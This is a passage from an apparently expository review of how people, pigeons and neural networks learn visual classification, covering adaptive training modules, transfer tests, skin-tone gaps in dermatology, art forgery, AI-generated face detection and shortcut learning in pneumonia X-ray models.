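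*Mastering Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skills Through a Perceptual and Adaptive Learning Module* (Krasne, Stevens and colleagues) tested a module that teaches 15 diagnoses from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The module contains 415 recordings, and only answers given within 15 seconds count toward dropping a diagnosis from practice. After each answer, learners see the right diagnosis, a description of its main features, and the recording with those features marked. Third-year medical students took 88 minutes on average to finish.

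In *The impact of a perceptual and adaptive learning module*, Romito, Krasne and colleagues (2016) tested a similar module with ultrasound videos of the heart and feedback that gave only the correct diagnosis. After an introductory lecture with an example of everything in the module, twelve trainee anesthesiologists used it for about half an hour and twelve others did not. All the tests in the table used new examples, except the ultrasound trainees' delayed test, which repeated the test they had taken at the start.

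| Learners | Before | Right after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings, trained as third-year students | 54% | 86% | 67% after about a year |
| Heart recordings, fourth-year students with no module training | 58% | – | – |
| Heart videos, trained | 38% | 79% | 67% after six months |
| Heart videos, untrained | 43% | – | 53% after six months |

These are large gains for so little time. The third-year students also became faster. They answered correctly within 15 seconds on 30% of the recordings before training, 66% right after it, and 50% about a year later. By then they had lost more than half of their gain in accuracy, but were still ahead of fourth-year students who had never used the module. Krasne and colleagues fitted a straight line to the losses and estimated that accuracy falls by about 13 percentage points a year. The drop from 86% to 67% is larger than that, perhaps because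 people forget fastest at first.

Neither study can show that the adaptive schedule produced the gains. The trained groups also got dozens or hundreds of extra examples with immediate feedback, and a module that chose its examples at random might have worked nearly as well. Romito and colleagues assigned trainees by their existing work rotations rather than at random, and Krasne and colleagues had no group that spent the same time on another exercise. Kellman and Krasne cite experiments in which their schedule beat random order and an older adaptive system, but Kellman was also an author of those experiments.

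Kellman also has a financial stake in the answer because he founded Insight Learning Technology, which sells these modules, and holds patents on the method. Both studies of heart diagnosis declare his interests. Kellman and Krasne's article mentions the patents but declares no conflicts of interest. On its sales page, *The Best New Way to Learn*, the company dismisses books, videos and lectures as ineffective for teaching these skills, which is a stronger claim than any of the studies tested.

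Students can also meet the software's standard of mastery and still misclassify many new examples. DiGirolamo and colleagues, who include Kellman and Krasne, used one of the modules to teach students five categories of skin tissue. Every student finished, which required classifying three slides in a row correctly from each category, but they averaged only 42% on 20 new slides, where guessing would average 20%.

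Luck may explain this. Someone who is right 40% of the time and never improves will get three right in a row after about 24 attempts on average, and these students saw about 60 slides per category. A longer run or a separate test on new cases would be a safer basis for dropping a category. The students had still learned something, because in the half-second test they told abnormal from normal slides with a d′ of 1.03 on slides they had never seen, and 0.78 on those where they said they were guessing.

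### One at a time or in pairs

If interleaving works by bringing out differences, showing two cases side by side might work even better. Marris and colleagues tried this with 71 new novices. Each trial showed two livers and gave both grades, and the novice matched each grade to a liver. The software began with pairs far apart in severity and moved to closer pairs as the novice improved.

The novices became good at the comparisons, but their error in grading single livers fell by only about a third of a grade, half as much as it did for novices who trained on one liver at a time. This is most likely because they had practiced a different task from the one on the test. Someone can know which of two livers is fattier without knowing whether it is a 4 or a 5. These novices also saw only half as many images of each liver, and a different mix of grades, so the experiment is a poor test of comparison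 in general. Pairs worked in Sha and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays, but there the test used the same question as the training. A hatchery could use pairs of similar-looking birds to show how they differ, but its trainees would still need practice judging one bird at a time.

### Labels alone or the feature marked

A minute of instruction about where to look helped novices sort pictures of chicks, which suggests that teachers should mark the distinguishing feature whenever they can. In 2019 Miyatsu, Nosofsky and colleagues found that this technique, which psychologists call feature highlighting, helped people learn to classify rocks. Marris and colleagues add that describing the features in words has helped only when something, such as a circle, linked each description to the right part of the picture. They also cite studies in which marking the location helped people learn to identify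 appendicitis in body scans and retain what they had learned about lesions in mammograms.

Marris and colleagues therefore expected that marking the relevant features would help people learn to grade livers. Their experts named three features: how bright the tissue was, how clearly white lines showed around the blood vessels, and whether the lower tissue was darker than the upper. The researchers taught 200 people with 90 livers in a single session. After each answer, half of them saw the correct grade along with arrows, circles and short descriptions of these features, and the rest saw only the correct grade. Half of each group also learned the features one at a time. Average error fell by about a third of a grade overall, but neither marking the features nor teaching them one at a time made a significant difference. With about 50 people in each combination, the experiment could have missed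 a small benefit, but there was evidently no benefit as large as the researchers had hoped for.

The experts' reasoning suggests why. When Marris and colleagues questioned them further, they found that this reasoning often differed from image to image. For example, an expert might first notice from the blood vessels that the ultrasound machine's gain, which affects the image's brightness, had been too high, and this would change which cues the expert considered next. A description of three features left out this reasoning. Brightness also varies by degrees, so an arrow can show where to look but not how bright the area must be. Marking is better suited to a broken hip or a chick's bead, because one place in the image usually decides the answer.

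Marking a feature also requires somebody who can find it. Nobody could have marked the feature in Raat and colleagues' lesion-free mammograms, so a teacher could offer only labels. For most skills, the teacher could mark the features that experts can point to, use labels alone for the rest, and compare the results with those of a group that gets only labels.

### The choices compared

| Choice | What speaks for it | Strength of the evidence |
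|---|---|---|
| More examples | Accuracy rises quickly at first, on hips and livers alike | Good for the first hour or so; little on how far the gains continue |
| A varied set that resembles real cases | Students trained only on difficult hips did worse | Moderate; the difficult set was also small |
| Reusing examples | 320 hips shown twice taught as much as 640 shown once | One study |
| Mixing the categories | Average advantage of 0.42 standard deviations in 59 studies | Strong overall, especially for painters' styles |
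| Adaptive scheduling | Large gains in under two hours, partly kept for 6 to 12 months | Good that the modules teach; weak that the schedule is the reason |
| Pairs | They bring out differences between similar cases | Weak; pairs did worse on livers, where the test was a different task |
| Labels alone | They need no account of the feature | Good for visible signs; weak for lesion-free mammograms |
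| Marking the feature | It helped with rocks, appendicitis and breast lesions | Moderate where one place decides the answer; no gain on livers |

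## Testing whether the learning transfers

Trainees can finish a course and still sort many new birds wrongly, so a hatchery has to test them on birds they didn't train on. It must also decide how much the test should differ from training. The easiest test uses new birds from the same flocks, while poor light or an unfamiliar breed makes it harder.

### New cases of the same kind

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) ran the easiest test on pigeons, using three kinds of medical image. Each pigeon pecked several times at an image on a touchscreen, then chose a blue or a yellow button, one for each category. A correct choice earned a food pellet. After a wrong choice, the image came back until the pigeon got it right. This is a very pure form of label-only training because nobody can tell a pigeon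 where to look.

The first task used microscope slides of breast tissue, half of them benign and half malignant. Each pigeon trained on 24 slides while the researchers held back another 24, with the two sets swapped for half of the pigeons. Accuracy rose from 50% to 85% in 15 days. The pigeons then practiced for five days with rotated and flipped copies added to discourage memorization. In the test, the researchers mixed the held-out slides into ordinary sessions and gave food after any response to them, so the pigeons could not learn the answers from the rewards.

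Two more experiments, each with four pigeons, used small patches cut from mammograms. In one, the pigeons had to detect microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. In the other, every patch contained a mass, and a biopsy had established whether it was benign or malignant. Each pigeon trained on 20 patches and took the test on 20 others.

| Images | Familiar, first test day | New, first test day | Familiar, next four days | New, next four days |
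|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 87% | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Calcifications | 83% | 69% | 84% | 72% |
| Masses | 71% | 50% | 74% | 44% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the pigeons had learned something about tissue slides that applied to new slides, and something less reliable about calcifications. On new masses, they did no better than chance, and Levenson and colleagues conclude that they had memorized the training patches.

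Training accuracy alone could not have revealed that the pigeons had memorized the masses. A pigeon can get 20 familiar patches right either by learning what malignant masses look like or by remembering which button produced food for each patch. Memorizing that many is within a pigeon's ability, since earlier research found that pigeons could remember more than 1,800 images. The two best pigeons on masses reached about 80% in training, close to the scores on familiar calcifications, but even they showed no reliable transfer. Seeing rotated copies from the first day did not prevent these pigeons from memorizing. Training on masses took 80 days, while pigeons reached 85% on the other tasks in about two weeks. This slow learning was a warning sign, but a pigeon might also be slow to learn a difficult category that it does eventually grasp.

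A learner who scores well on new instances has picked up something that the training and test cases share, but it may not be what the experts use. The malignant slides tended to be darker and have more contrast than the benign ones, so Levenson and colleagues trained four other pigeons on slides in a single purple hue, with brightness and contrast evened out by hand. These pigeons learned their training slides well but did worse on new slides than the pigeons that saw full color. When they later began training on both sets, they were right on 90% of the original slides and 74% of the others. The pigeons that saw full color had probably relied partly on color or brightness. Testing on held-out slides could not reveal this, because all the slides came from one medical center and were stained the same way.

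Levenson and colleagues also found that the four pigeons' combined votes separated benign from malignant slides almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 for each pigeon alone. But all four had trained on every slide by then, so the result doesn't show how well combined votes would classify new ones.

### Familiar cases under changed conditions

After the four pigeons had learned all 48 single-hue slides, the researchers showed them the same slides after JPEG compression, which shrinks an image file by discarding detail. The pigeons were right on 94% of the uncompressed slides, 79% of those compressed to about a fifteenth of their size, and 73% of those compressed to about a twenty-seventh. They had seen every slide before, so the drop in accuracy must have come from the compression.

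For the next 15 days, the pigeons earned food for compressed slides only when they answered correctly. Their accuracy recovered to 92% at the milder compression and 90% at the stronger one, compared with 95% on the uncompressed slides. They may have learned to ignore the effects of compression, or memorized the compressed versions too. The experiment did not test them on compressed slides they had never seen in any form, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

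Some changes can reduce accuracy more than others. When the pigeons that saw full color were first shown rotated and flipped slides, they got 77% right, compared with 86% for slides in their original position, a difference that could be due to chance. When they were first shown slides at a higher magnification, they did better than guessing but worse than the accuracy they had reached at the lower magnification. A hatchery that tests its trainees in dim light therefore learns little about how they will do with wet or dirty birds.

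### A new region of the same categories

The pigeons' test images were all similar to their training images. In 2012 Casale, Roeder and Ashby trained people to sort striped discs from one part of a range, then tested them on discs from another part. The test discs looked quite different from those in training, but the same boundary still separated the categories. These discs are common in research on COVIS, the theory that people have separate verbal and implicit learning systems.

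Qadri, Ashby and colleagues repeated the experiment with pigeons in *Testing analogical rule transfer in pigeons (Columba livia)*. The table gives the center of each category in one version of their design. The first number is the tilt of the bars and the second is how many bars there are, both on scales from 0 to 100.

| Task | Category | Training discs (tilt, bars) | Test discs (tilt, bars) |
|---|---|---|---|
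| Rule-based | A | 36.3, 22.5 | 36.3, 77.5 |
| Rule-based | B | 63.7, 22.5 | 63.7, 77.5 |
| Information-integration | A | 20.9, 40.3 | 59.7, 79.2 |
| Information-integration | B | 40.3, 20.9 | 79.2, 59.7 |

In the rule-based task, a disc with a tilt below 50 belongs to A, however many bars it has. In the information-integration task, a disc belongs to A if it is higher on the bar scale than on the tilt scale. This rule also holds for the test discs, but it sounds strange in words. Edmunds, Inkster and colleagues (2020) phrase it as "more bars than the bars are upright" in *Absence of cross-modality analogical transfer in perceptual categorization*, and admit that this sounds nonsensical.

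In all three of the 2012 experiments, people who had learned the rule-based task transferred it almost perfectly to the new discs. Casale, Roeder and Ashby found no transfer after the information-integration task. COVIS had predicted both results, because only its verbal system learns rules that apply beyond the training region. If finding a tumor is an information-integration task, as Ashby and Valentin believe, novices who train on labeled examples may learn nothing useful about cases outside the range of those examples.

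But a learner without any verbal rule could produce the same pattern. Suppose a learner judges by similarity to stored examples, as in the context model, and gives equal attention to tilt and number of bars. In the rule-based task, the center of the test A's is 55 units from the center of the training A's and 82.4 from the center of the training B's. The change in the number of bars adds 55 units to both distances, so it cancels when the model computes each category's share of the similarity. The model therefore sorts the new discs about as well as the old ones.

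In the information-integration task, the center of the test A's is equally far from the centers of the training A's (38.8 + 38.9 = 77.7 units) and the training B's (19.4 + 58.3 = 77.7 units). Similarity therefore favors neither category, and the model guesses. This makes the difference in transfer weaker evidence for a separate verbal system than it seems, although the calculation doesn't show that people lacked a rule.

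Pigeons are useful here because they have no words. Qadri and colleagues trained eight, and seven learned their task. Each of the seven then judged 72 test discs and got food whatever it answered. The three pigeons from the rule-based task scored 64%, 64% and 81%. The four from the information-integration task scored 32%, 42%, 46% and 47%. Three rule-based pigeons are too few for a good estimate, and they transferred less well than people did, but they did better than chance in a region they had never seen. The pigeons had taken about equally long to learn the two tasks, 31 and 28 sessions on average. Qadri and colleagues conclude that a single associative mechanism could explain both the learning and the transfer, provided that pigeons represent tilt and number of bars separately.

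Their second experiment shows how much a transfer score depends on the choice of test cases. The same seven pigeons judged discs from ten small clusters elsewhere in the range, many of them closer to the training discs. This time, the information-integration pigeons scored 61% to 68%, with no further training on the boundary except ordinary practice sessions. One pigeon chose B for nine of the ten discs in a cluster that lay beyond the A's, on the far side from the B's. An average over all ten clusters therefore combines regions where a pigeon was reliably right, regions where it was guessing, and at least one where it was reliably wrong.

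The scattered clusters also test whether a learner is using a rule. A learner who sorts discs by tilt should find the most extreme tilts easiest, even if they are far from any training disc. Only one of the three rule-based pigeons showed this pattern. The other two did worse farther from the boundary, as if their learning faded with distance from the training discs.

Skills without a verbal rule can also transfer. In an experiment by Soto and Ashby, people who sorted blends of unfamiliar faces transferred a difference they had no name for. Another group sorted faces by a combination of gender and emotional expression, and transferred less well even though both features are easy to name. At least with these faces, having to combine two features limited transfer more than lacking a word for one. A chick sexer who judges a single unnamed quality may therefore cope better with an unfamiliar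 breed than one who balances two familiar measurements.

The discs also make transfer easier to test than it usually is. They vary in two known ways, so an experimenter can choose a test disc for which a rule account and a similarity account give different predictions. Mammograms vary in many ways that nobody has listed, so a researcher who collects images from another hospital can't tell how much they differ from the training images in the respects that matter.

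### Transfer across senses and tasks

Even a rule that people can state may fail to help when the cases change completely. Edmunds and colleagues trained students to sort pictures of a line that varied in length and in its height within a box. The students then sorted tones that varied in duration and pitch, without feedback. Line length corresponded to duration and line height to pitch, so the categories had the same structure in both tasks. One group learned categories defined by a rule joining two conditions with "and". The other group's categories required combining the two features, as in an information-integration task. Other students sorted the tones without training on the pictures.

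The trained students did no better on the tones than the untrained ones, whichever structure they had learned. About 38% of those who had learned the "and" rule correctly described how the pictures matched the tones, but they did no better than those who described the match wrongly. Edmunds and colleagues suggest that knowing the rule may not be enough if people cannot tell how short a "short" tone has to be. They might need some feedback on the tones to learn this.

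This result does not contradict the 2012 experiments, because their rule-based task involved one feature instead of two and their test cases were still discs. The tones also left limited room to show improvement. Untrained people usually sorted them by a single feature, and someone who picks the correct side of one feature can score 75% without having learned the categories. Many participants, trained or not, sorted the tones consistently but swapped the labels, which put their accuracy near 30%. The researchers therefore measured how far each person's score was from chance in either direction.

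In *Analogical Transfer and Recognition Memory in Relational Classification Learning*, Snoddy and Kurtz report that people who had learned categories defined by relations among parts were more accurate when they met the same relations in a different domain. Transfer to very different cases is evidently possible for some categories, so the failure with tones should not count as a general limit.

The training task also affects what people can transfer, even when they see the same cases. Kattner, Cox and Green (2016), in *Transfer in Rule-Based Category Learning Depends on the Training Task*, used drawings of feathers in four categories, A to D. For most participants, the categories differed in the angle of the branches, with averages of 15, 35, 55 and 75 degrees. Some participants practiced choosing between two categories, such as A or B, and others practiced saying whether a feather belonged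 to one named category. The test was to choose between B and C, which nobody had practiced.

Practice at telling A from B and C from D tended not to carry over to telling B from C, while practice on one category at a time did. A person can learn to separate A from B, and C from D, by remembering a cutoff for each pair, but this doesn't give them a cutoff between B and C. Someone who has learned which angles belong to B and which to C can tell the two apart without further practice. Hélie, Shamloo and Ell (2017), in *The effect of training methodology on knowledge representation in categorization*, likewise found that some training methods mainly taught people what separates the categories, while others taught them more about what each category is like.

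Kattner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Green and others in which people judged whether a striped patch was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise from a reference angle. One group's reference was always 45 degrees, while the other's changed on every trial. The two groups saw nearly the same patches, but only the group with changing references improved at judging patches around a very different angle. A medical student who has practiced telling pneumonia only from healthy lungs may similarly struggle to tell it from another disease, even after seeing hundreds of examples of both.

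### New categories

The hardest test uses categories that were absent from training. A birdwatcher can't name a species whose name they never learned, so an examiner can instead show two birds and ask whether they belong to the same species, or show one bird and ask whether it belongs to any species the birdwatcher knows.

In 2005 James Tanaka, Tim Curran and David Sheinberg used the first of these questions. People spent six days learning to classify ten species of owl and ten species of wading bird, either by species, such as "eastern screech owl", or only by family, as "owl" or "wading bird". They practiced equally with both groups. Before and after training, they judged whether pairs of birds belonged to the same species.

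Learning birds by species improved these judgments more than learning them by family. The advantage held for new pictures of the trained species and for untrained species. Both kinds of training involved the same amount of exposure, so exposure can't explain the difference. The finer labels probably made people attend to details that also distinguish other species. Teachers who want learners to cope with new categories should therefore use specific labels where experts can supply them, such as the name of the disease instead of "abnormal".

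The result means less than "people learned to recognize new species". A person can see that two owls differ without knowing either one's name, or which differences would mark a third owl as another species. Transfer also depends on whether the new categories vary in the same ways as the old ones. Different people's faces largely do not, but the new birds apparently had more in common with the trained ones.

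### A test protocol

A hatchery could test its trainees with several sets of birds, each of which is new in a different way.

| Test set | Birds | What a good score is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | New birds from the training flocks | Trainees learned more than the individual birds |
| Changed conditions | Training birds under a dimmer lamp | The skill survives this change when the birds are familiar |
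| New instances under changed conditions | New birds from the training flocks, under the dimmer lamp | The skill survives the change without help from memory |
| Unfamiliar group | Birds of a breed absent from training | What trainees learned also holds for this breed |

The hatchery should choose these sets before training starts and hold out whole groups of cases. If a researcher shuffles all the available X-rays and sets aside every fifth one, images of the same patient will often end up in both the training and test sets. A learner could then do well by recognizing the patient. The researcher should hold out whole patients to test new instances and whole hospitals to test a new source. Every rotated, compressed or cropped copy of an image has to stay in the same set as the original. Holding out several hospitals or breeds is better than holding out one, since a learner may do well on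 a single group only because that group happens to resemble the training set.

Trainees should get no feedback during the test. A person who hears "correct" after each answer can learn the new cases during the test, so the score will reflect both transfer and new learning. With animals, the experimenter can reward every response, right or wrong, as Levenson's and Qadri's teams did. Qadri and colleagues describe macaques that seemed to extend a rule to a new region as well as people did while getting feedback on each answer. In a later study without informative feedback, the macaques' accuracy dropped in the new region, while people's did not. A neural network's weights should likewise stay fixed during the test. Developers should also avoid using test scores to choose among versions of the network, because the chosen version's score will then tend to be too high.

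The hatchery should test the trainees before the course and give the same tests to untrained people, because a good score alone doesn't show that the training helped. Without an untrained group, Edmunds and colleagues could have mistaken people's habit of sorting tones by one feature for transfer. A second test some weeks later is also worthwhile, because the novices who learned to judge mammograms in half a second lost most of their gain within about a week.

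Each set must contain enough different cases. A trainee who is right 80% of the time in the long run will score from about 64% to 96% on most tests of 25 birds, and from about 72% to 88% on most tests of 100. Showing 25 birds four times tells you less about accuracy than showing 100 birds once, because a trainee who misreads an unusual bead will probably misread it every time.

The hatchery should report the score on each test set separately, and list errors on males and females separately within each set. Suppose a trainee is right on 95% of new birds from familiar flocks, 80% of new birds under the dim lamp, and 50% of birds from an unfamiliar breed. If these make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the test, the overall score is 90.5%. A manager who saw only that number would not know that the trainee was guessing on the new breed.

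## Finding out why trained recognition fails on unfamiliar cases

A hatchery that scores each group of birds separately can tell when its trainees are guessing on an unfamiliar breed, but it can't tell why from the scores alone. The trainees may never have seen a bead of that shape, they may be matching each bird to one they remember, or they may be judging by a feature that only happened to correlate with sex in the training flocks. These problems have different remedies, so it is worth finding the cause before buying more birds.

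### Two rules that fit the same labels

Most of these failures have a common root, which is that many rules fit the same training labels and disagree only on other cases.

Suppose a medical student learns to recognize the rash of Lyme disease from photographs of light skin, where it typically looks like a red or pink bull's-eye. On darker skin it may be brown, black, purple or off-white (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024, *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*). The student could have learned the rule "a red ring means Lyme disease" or the rule "a ring of any color means Lyme disease". The cases below are invented.

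| Case | Right answer | "Red ring" rule | "Any ring" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: red ring, light skin | Lyme | Lyme | Lyme |
| Training: red patches, light skin | Not Lyme | Not Lyme | Not Lyme |
| Training: brown mole, light skin | Not Lyme | Not Lyme | Not Lyme |
| New: red ring, light skin | Lyme | Lyme | Lyme |
| New: brown ring, dark skin | Lyme | **Not Lyme** | Lyme |

Both rules are right on every training case, so testing the student on a thousand more photographs like these would not tell them apart, but testing it on a single labeled photograph of the brown ring would.

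D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different rules that do about equally well on held-out cases from the training source. To demonstrate this, they trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks had the same design and training images, and differed only in the random numbers that started the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied significantly more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Two of the networks gave almost equally trustworthy probabilities for each of the four familiar cameras, but behaved quite differently on the fifth. The shared design and training images did not determine how a network would treat the new camera, so its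 behavior there depended on the random numbers.

The same thing happens with everyday photographs. Pairs of identically trained image networks gave different labels to about 25% of ordinary test photographs, and to 51% of photographs of the same kinds of object from a dataset collected differently.

This suggests a check that doesn't need correct labels for the unfamiliar cases. A developer can train several copies of a network and look for cases where they disagree, since the training labels evidently didn't determine the answer there. A hatchery could likewise look for birds that trainees from the same course classify differently. Agreement is less informative, because every copy may have learned the same wrong rule if that rule was the easiest to learn.

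### Resemblance to an earlier case

Doctors seem to diagnose partly by remembering individual patients. In *Role of specific similarity in a medical diagnostic task*, Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) had medical residents and general practitioners diagnose skin disorders after seeing other cases in the same setting. The doctors did better on new cases that looked like earlier ones. An earlier case of the same disease helped less if it looked different, so simply having the disease in mind doesn't explain the result. The effect persisted after two weeks and was about the same whether doctors gave a quick first impression or argued for several diagnoses before choosing. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* estimates that resemblance to a particular earlier case accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in the dermatology studies.

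Resemblance helped in these comparisons because the look-alikes had the same disease. It should cause errors when a patient looks like a remembered patient who had a different disease. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that experts still made a significant share of their errors on slides that residents found relatively easy. They argue that this is hard to explain if expertise means mastering complex rules, but easier if experts sometimes confuse a case with an earlier look-alike. This is plausible, but experts could also make these errors through inattention.

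A better test deliberately includes look-alikes. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, describe an experiment in which Allen and Brooks gave people a rule for sorting imaginary animals. An animal was a "builder" if it had at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body and spots), and a "digger" otherwise. People practiced on eight animals, then sorted eight new ones, each a copy of a practice animal with its spots added or removed. This changed the category of half the copies. People were slower or less accurate on those copies, even though they knew a rule that was always right.

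Thibaut and Gelaes noticed that the copies that changed category were also harder for other reasons. For example, people who checked the features in the stated order needed all three to classify these copies, but only two to classify the rest. When Thibaut and Gelaes corrected for this and another imbalance, 24 students showed no effect of resemblance. The effect returned when the copies looked more like the originals. So an old case can apparently interfere with a rule that people know, but only when the new case looks very much like it.

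A hatchery can run the same check by testing trainees on pairs of new birds that both look like a particular training bird, though only one shares its sex. Rare types that resemble a common bead of the other sex would be ideal for the opposite-sex bird. If trainees do much worse on the opposite-sex birds, they are relying on resemblance, as pigeons would if they had memorized mammogram masses. For a network, an engineer can find the training cases closest to a misjudged case in the network's features and check whether they have the label the network wrongly gave.

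Teachers shouldn't respond by telling beginners to ignore resemblance. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that 12 medical students who had not yet started clinical training did better, especially on atypical cases, when they relied on similarity to earlier cases, while residents did better with an analytic strategy. The sample was tiny, but the result fits the idea that beginners have few good rules to apply.

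### Populations missing from training

Groh and colleagues tested whether physicians have the same problem as the student in the invented example. They showed physicians from 39 countries photographs of 46 skin diseases, 364 in all, spread almost evenly across skin tones, and asked for up to three diagnoses of each. The main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians. Dermatologists included the right diagnosis 38% of the time, and primary-care physicians 19%. The scores are low partly because the physicians had to type a diagnosis rather than pick one from a short list, and couldn't examine or question the patient.

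Dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right five percentage points less often on dark skin, and primary-care physicians' was right three points less often. Dermatologists' accuracy fell much further for some diseases, by 20 points for Lyme disease, 19 for pityriasis rosea and 18 for atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema that looks red on lighter skin and purple on darker skin. When a correct answer among any of their three diagnoses counted, lichen planus was the only main disease that dermatologists recognized more often on dark skin. Its classic violet color is more common there, but the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

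The evidence is mixed on whether physicians do worse on dark skin because they see too few patients who have it. Primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light. Dermatologists' results showed no such link to the patients they saw. In *Does clinical exposure to different skin tones during training improve diagnostic ability?*, Shammoon, Coulson and colleagues (2025) gave 411 final-year medical students and doctors a quiz on 11 conditions, each shown once on white skin and once on darker skin. People who mostly saw white patients scored 0.40 points lower on the darker skin, and people who mostly saw non-white patients scored 0.46 points lower. Both groups therefore made about one extra mistake on darker skin for every 25 pairs of patients.

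Shammoon and colleagues conclude that contact with patients isn't enough and that teaching materials need more varied pictures. This could be right, because a textbook picture comes with a reliable label, while a student who misreads a rash on a ward may never find out. But the study didn't test textbooks, and it used patients' ethnicity as a rough stand-in for skin tone. Each photograph also showed a different person, so some may have been clearer than others. Participants who mostly saw white patients recognized one condition, Henoch-Schönlein purpura, in 61% of cases on darker skin and only 34% on white skin. In another test, reported in *Evaluation of dermatologic diagnostic ability on skin of colour*, Greene, Ghalambor and colleagues (2024) found no significant overall gap among students in their first two years of medical school, who scored 62% on white skin and 66% on darker skin.

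One remedy is to train people on the missing cases. In *Novel Education Modules Addressing the Underrepresentation of Skin of Color*, Slaught, Madu and colleagues (2021) cite a review that found dark skin in only about 10% of the images in six dermatology textbooks, so they built adaptive modules for medical students in Botswana from photographs of dark skin, many from local clinics. Three modules taught the terms for describing a rash, and a fourth taught the 15 most common diagnoses in the region, with an average of 33 images per category. Between 45 and 49 of the 53 fourth-year students finished each module, and all four modules together took under two hours. On new images, accuracy and speed improved by about two standard deviations.

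Only 14 to 19 students took each of the later tests, typically three to five months after training. They were still more accurate than before the course, significantly so on three of the four modules, but had lost more of their speed. They had also spent time in a dermatology clinic, so the improvement can't be credited to the modules alone. A larger gap is that no group trained on light skin and then took the same tests, so the study shows that people can learn from pictures of dark skin, but not how much worse they would have done with the usual pictures. *Testing undergraduate medical students' ability to correctly identify skin conditions*, a German study from 2026, has a similar limitation. Its students recognized all eight conditions more often after a seminar on darker skin, but they too were compared with their own earlier scores.

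A teacher could test whether a failure came from a population missing from the training images by training one group of students on light skin and another on the same number of images of light and dark skin, then testing everyone on dark skin. For networks, the first step is to report accuracy for each skin type. D'Amour and colleagues did this for ten identically trained skin-disease networks and found that accuracy differed more from network to network on some skin types than it did overall. Chance could explain most of this, but probably not the variation on type IV, a medium brown on the six-point scale that dermatologists use.

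A network that is about equally accurate across skin tones may still not close the gap in its users' accuracy between light and dark skin. Groh and colleagues also gave physicians suggestions from such a network. With its help, primary-care physicians' leading diagnosis was right 22% of the time on the eight main diseases, up from 13%. But their accuracy improved more on light skin, so the gap widened by five percentage points. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care physicians may not know which of the network's diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin.

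### Deliberate imitation

Some physicians are unfamiliar with photographs of dark skin by accident, but a forger looks for cases that will fool experts. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, announced the discovery of a masterpiece by Johannes Vermeer, *The Supper at Emmaus*, and a museum in Rotterdam acquired it. The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren had recently forged it, using a synthetic resin to harden the paint so that it would seem centuries old. He sold more false Vermeers, including one that ended up with the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. After the war, the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He confessed to forgery and painted another "Vermeer" in custody to prove it. Chemical tests then found the resin in his pictures.

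Few genuine Vermeers survive, and some scholars suspected that he had also painted religious scenes in an Italian manner. Van Meegeren forged the kind of picture they were hoping to find. They had learned what Vermeer's work looked like from genuine paintings, and studying those alone could not teach them to distinguish a Vermeer from a painting made to satisfy people who know his work.

The mistake also spoiled the examples, because once *Emmaus* counted as a Vermeer, a later forgery could pass by resembling it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that van Meegeren's pictures became easy to tell from Vermeer's after people took them off the list of Vermeers and could compare the two groups. The chemical tests supplied an outcome label, whereas asking more connoisseurs before then would have produced a consensus label based partly on forgeries.

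Researchers can now use computer-generated faces to study this type of failure with hundreds of participants. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary people and "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. Some participants first took a five-minute course that pointed out flaws in six generated faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and gave feedback on ten practice trials. Each participant then took one of two tests, either judging whether single faces were real or picking the generated face from a pair.

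| Participants | Single faces (d′), untrained | Single faces (d′), trained | Pairs correct, untrained | Pairs correct, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognizers | 0.02 | 0.74 | 54% | 64% |
| Ordinary people | −0.49 | −0.07 | 42% | 48% |

Untrained ordinary people did worse than chance because generated faces looked more real to them than real photographs did. One proposed reason is that the generator produces unusually average faces, which people mistake for familiar ones. Training removed this error but only brought ordinary people up to chance. Super-recognizers improved about as much and ended up clearly above chance. Gray and colleagues take this as a sign that super-recognizers' advantage comes from something other than spotting flaws. Earlier training courses also had mixed results. One raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. In another trial, people given one of three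 kinds of training scored around 60%, compared with 51% for people without training, but the differences were not significant.

The course depends on flaws that the next generator may not produce. In an earlier study, untrained super-recognizers beat chance on faces from StyleGAN2, but they did no better than guessing on faces from its successor, the program Gray and colleagues used. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, a 2025 study that used ChatGPT to make the images, reports that people could not tell the two apart, even though familiarity greatly helps people recognize someone across photographs.

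Researchers should test people on fakes from a generator that was absent from training, to check whether a course teaches more than the flaws of a single generator. Gray and colleagues used the same generator for training and testing. Automatic detectors need this check too, because they often rely on distinctive flaws, as *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* notes.

### Shortcuts

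Sometimes the wrong rule fits the training labels better than the right one does. In a well-known medical example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the National Institutes of Health images, so anyone who knew where an X-ray came from could make a good guess without looking at the lungs.

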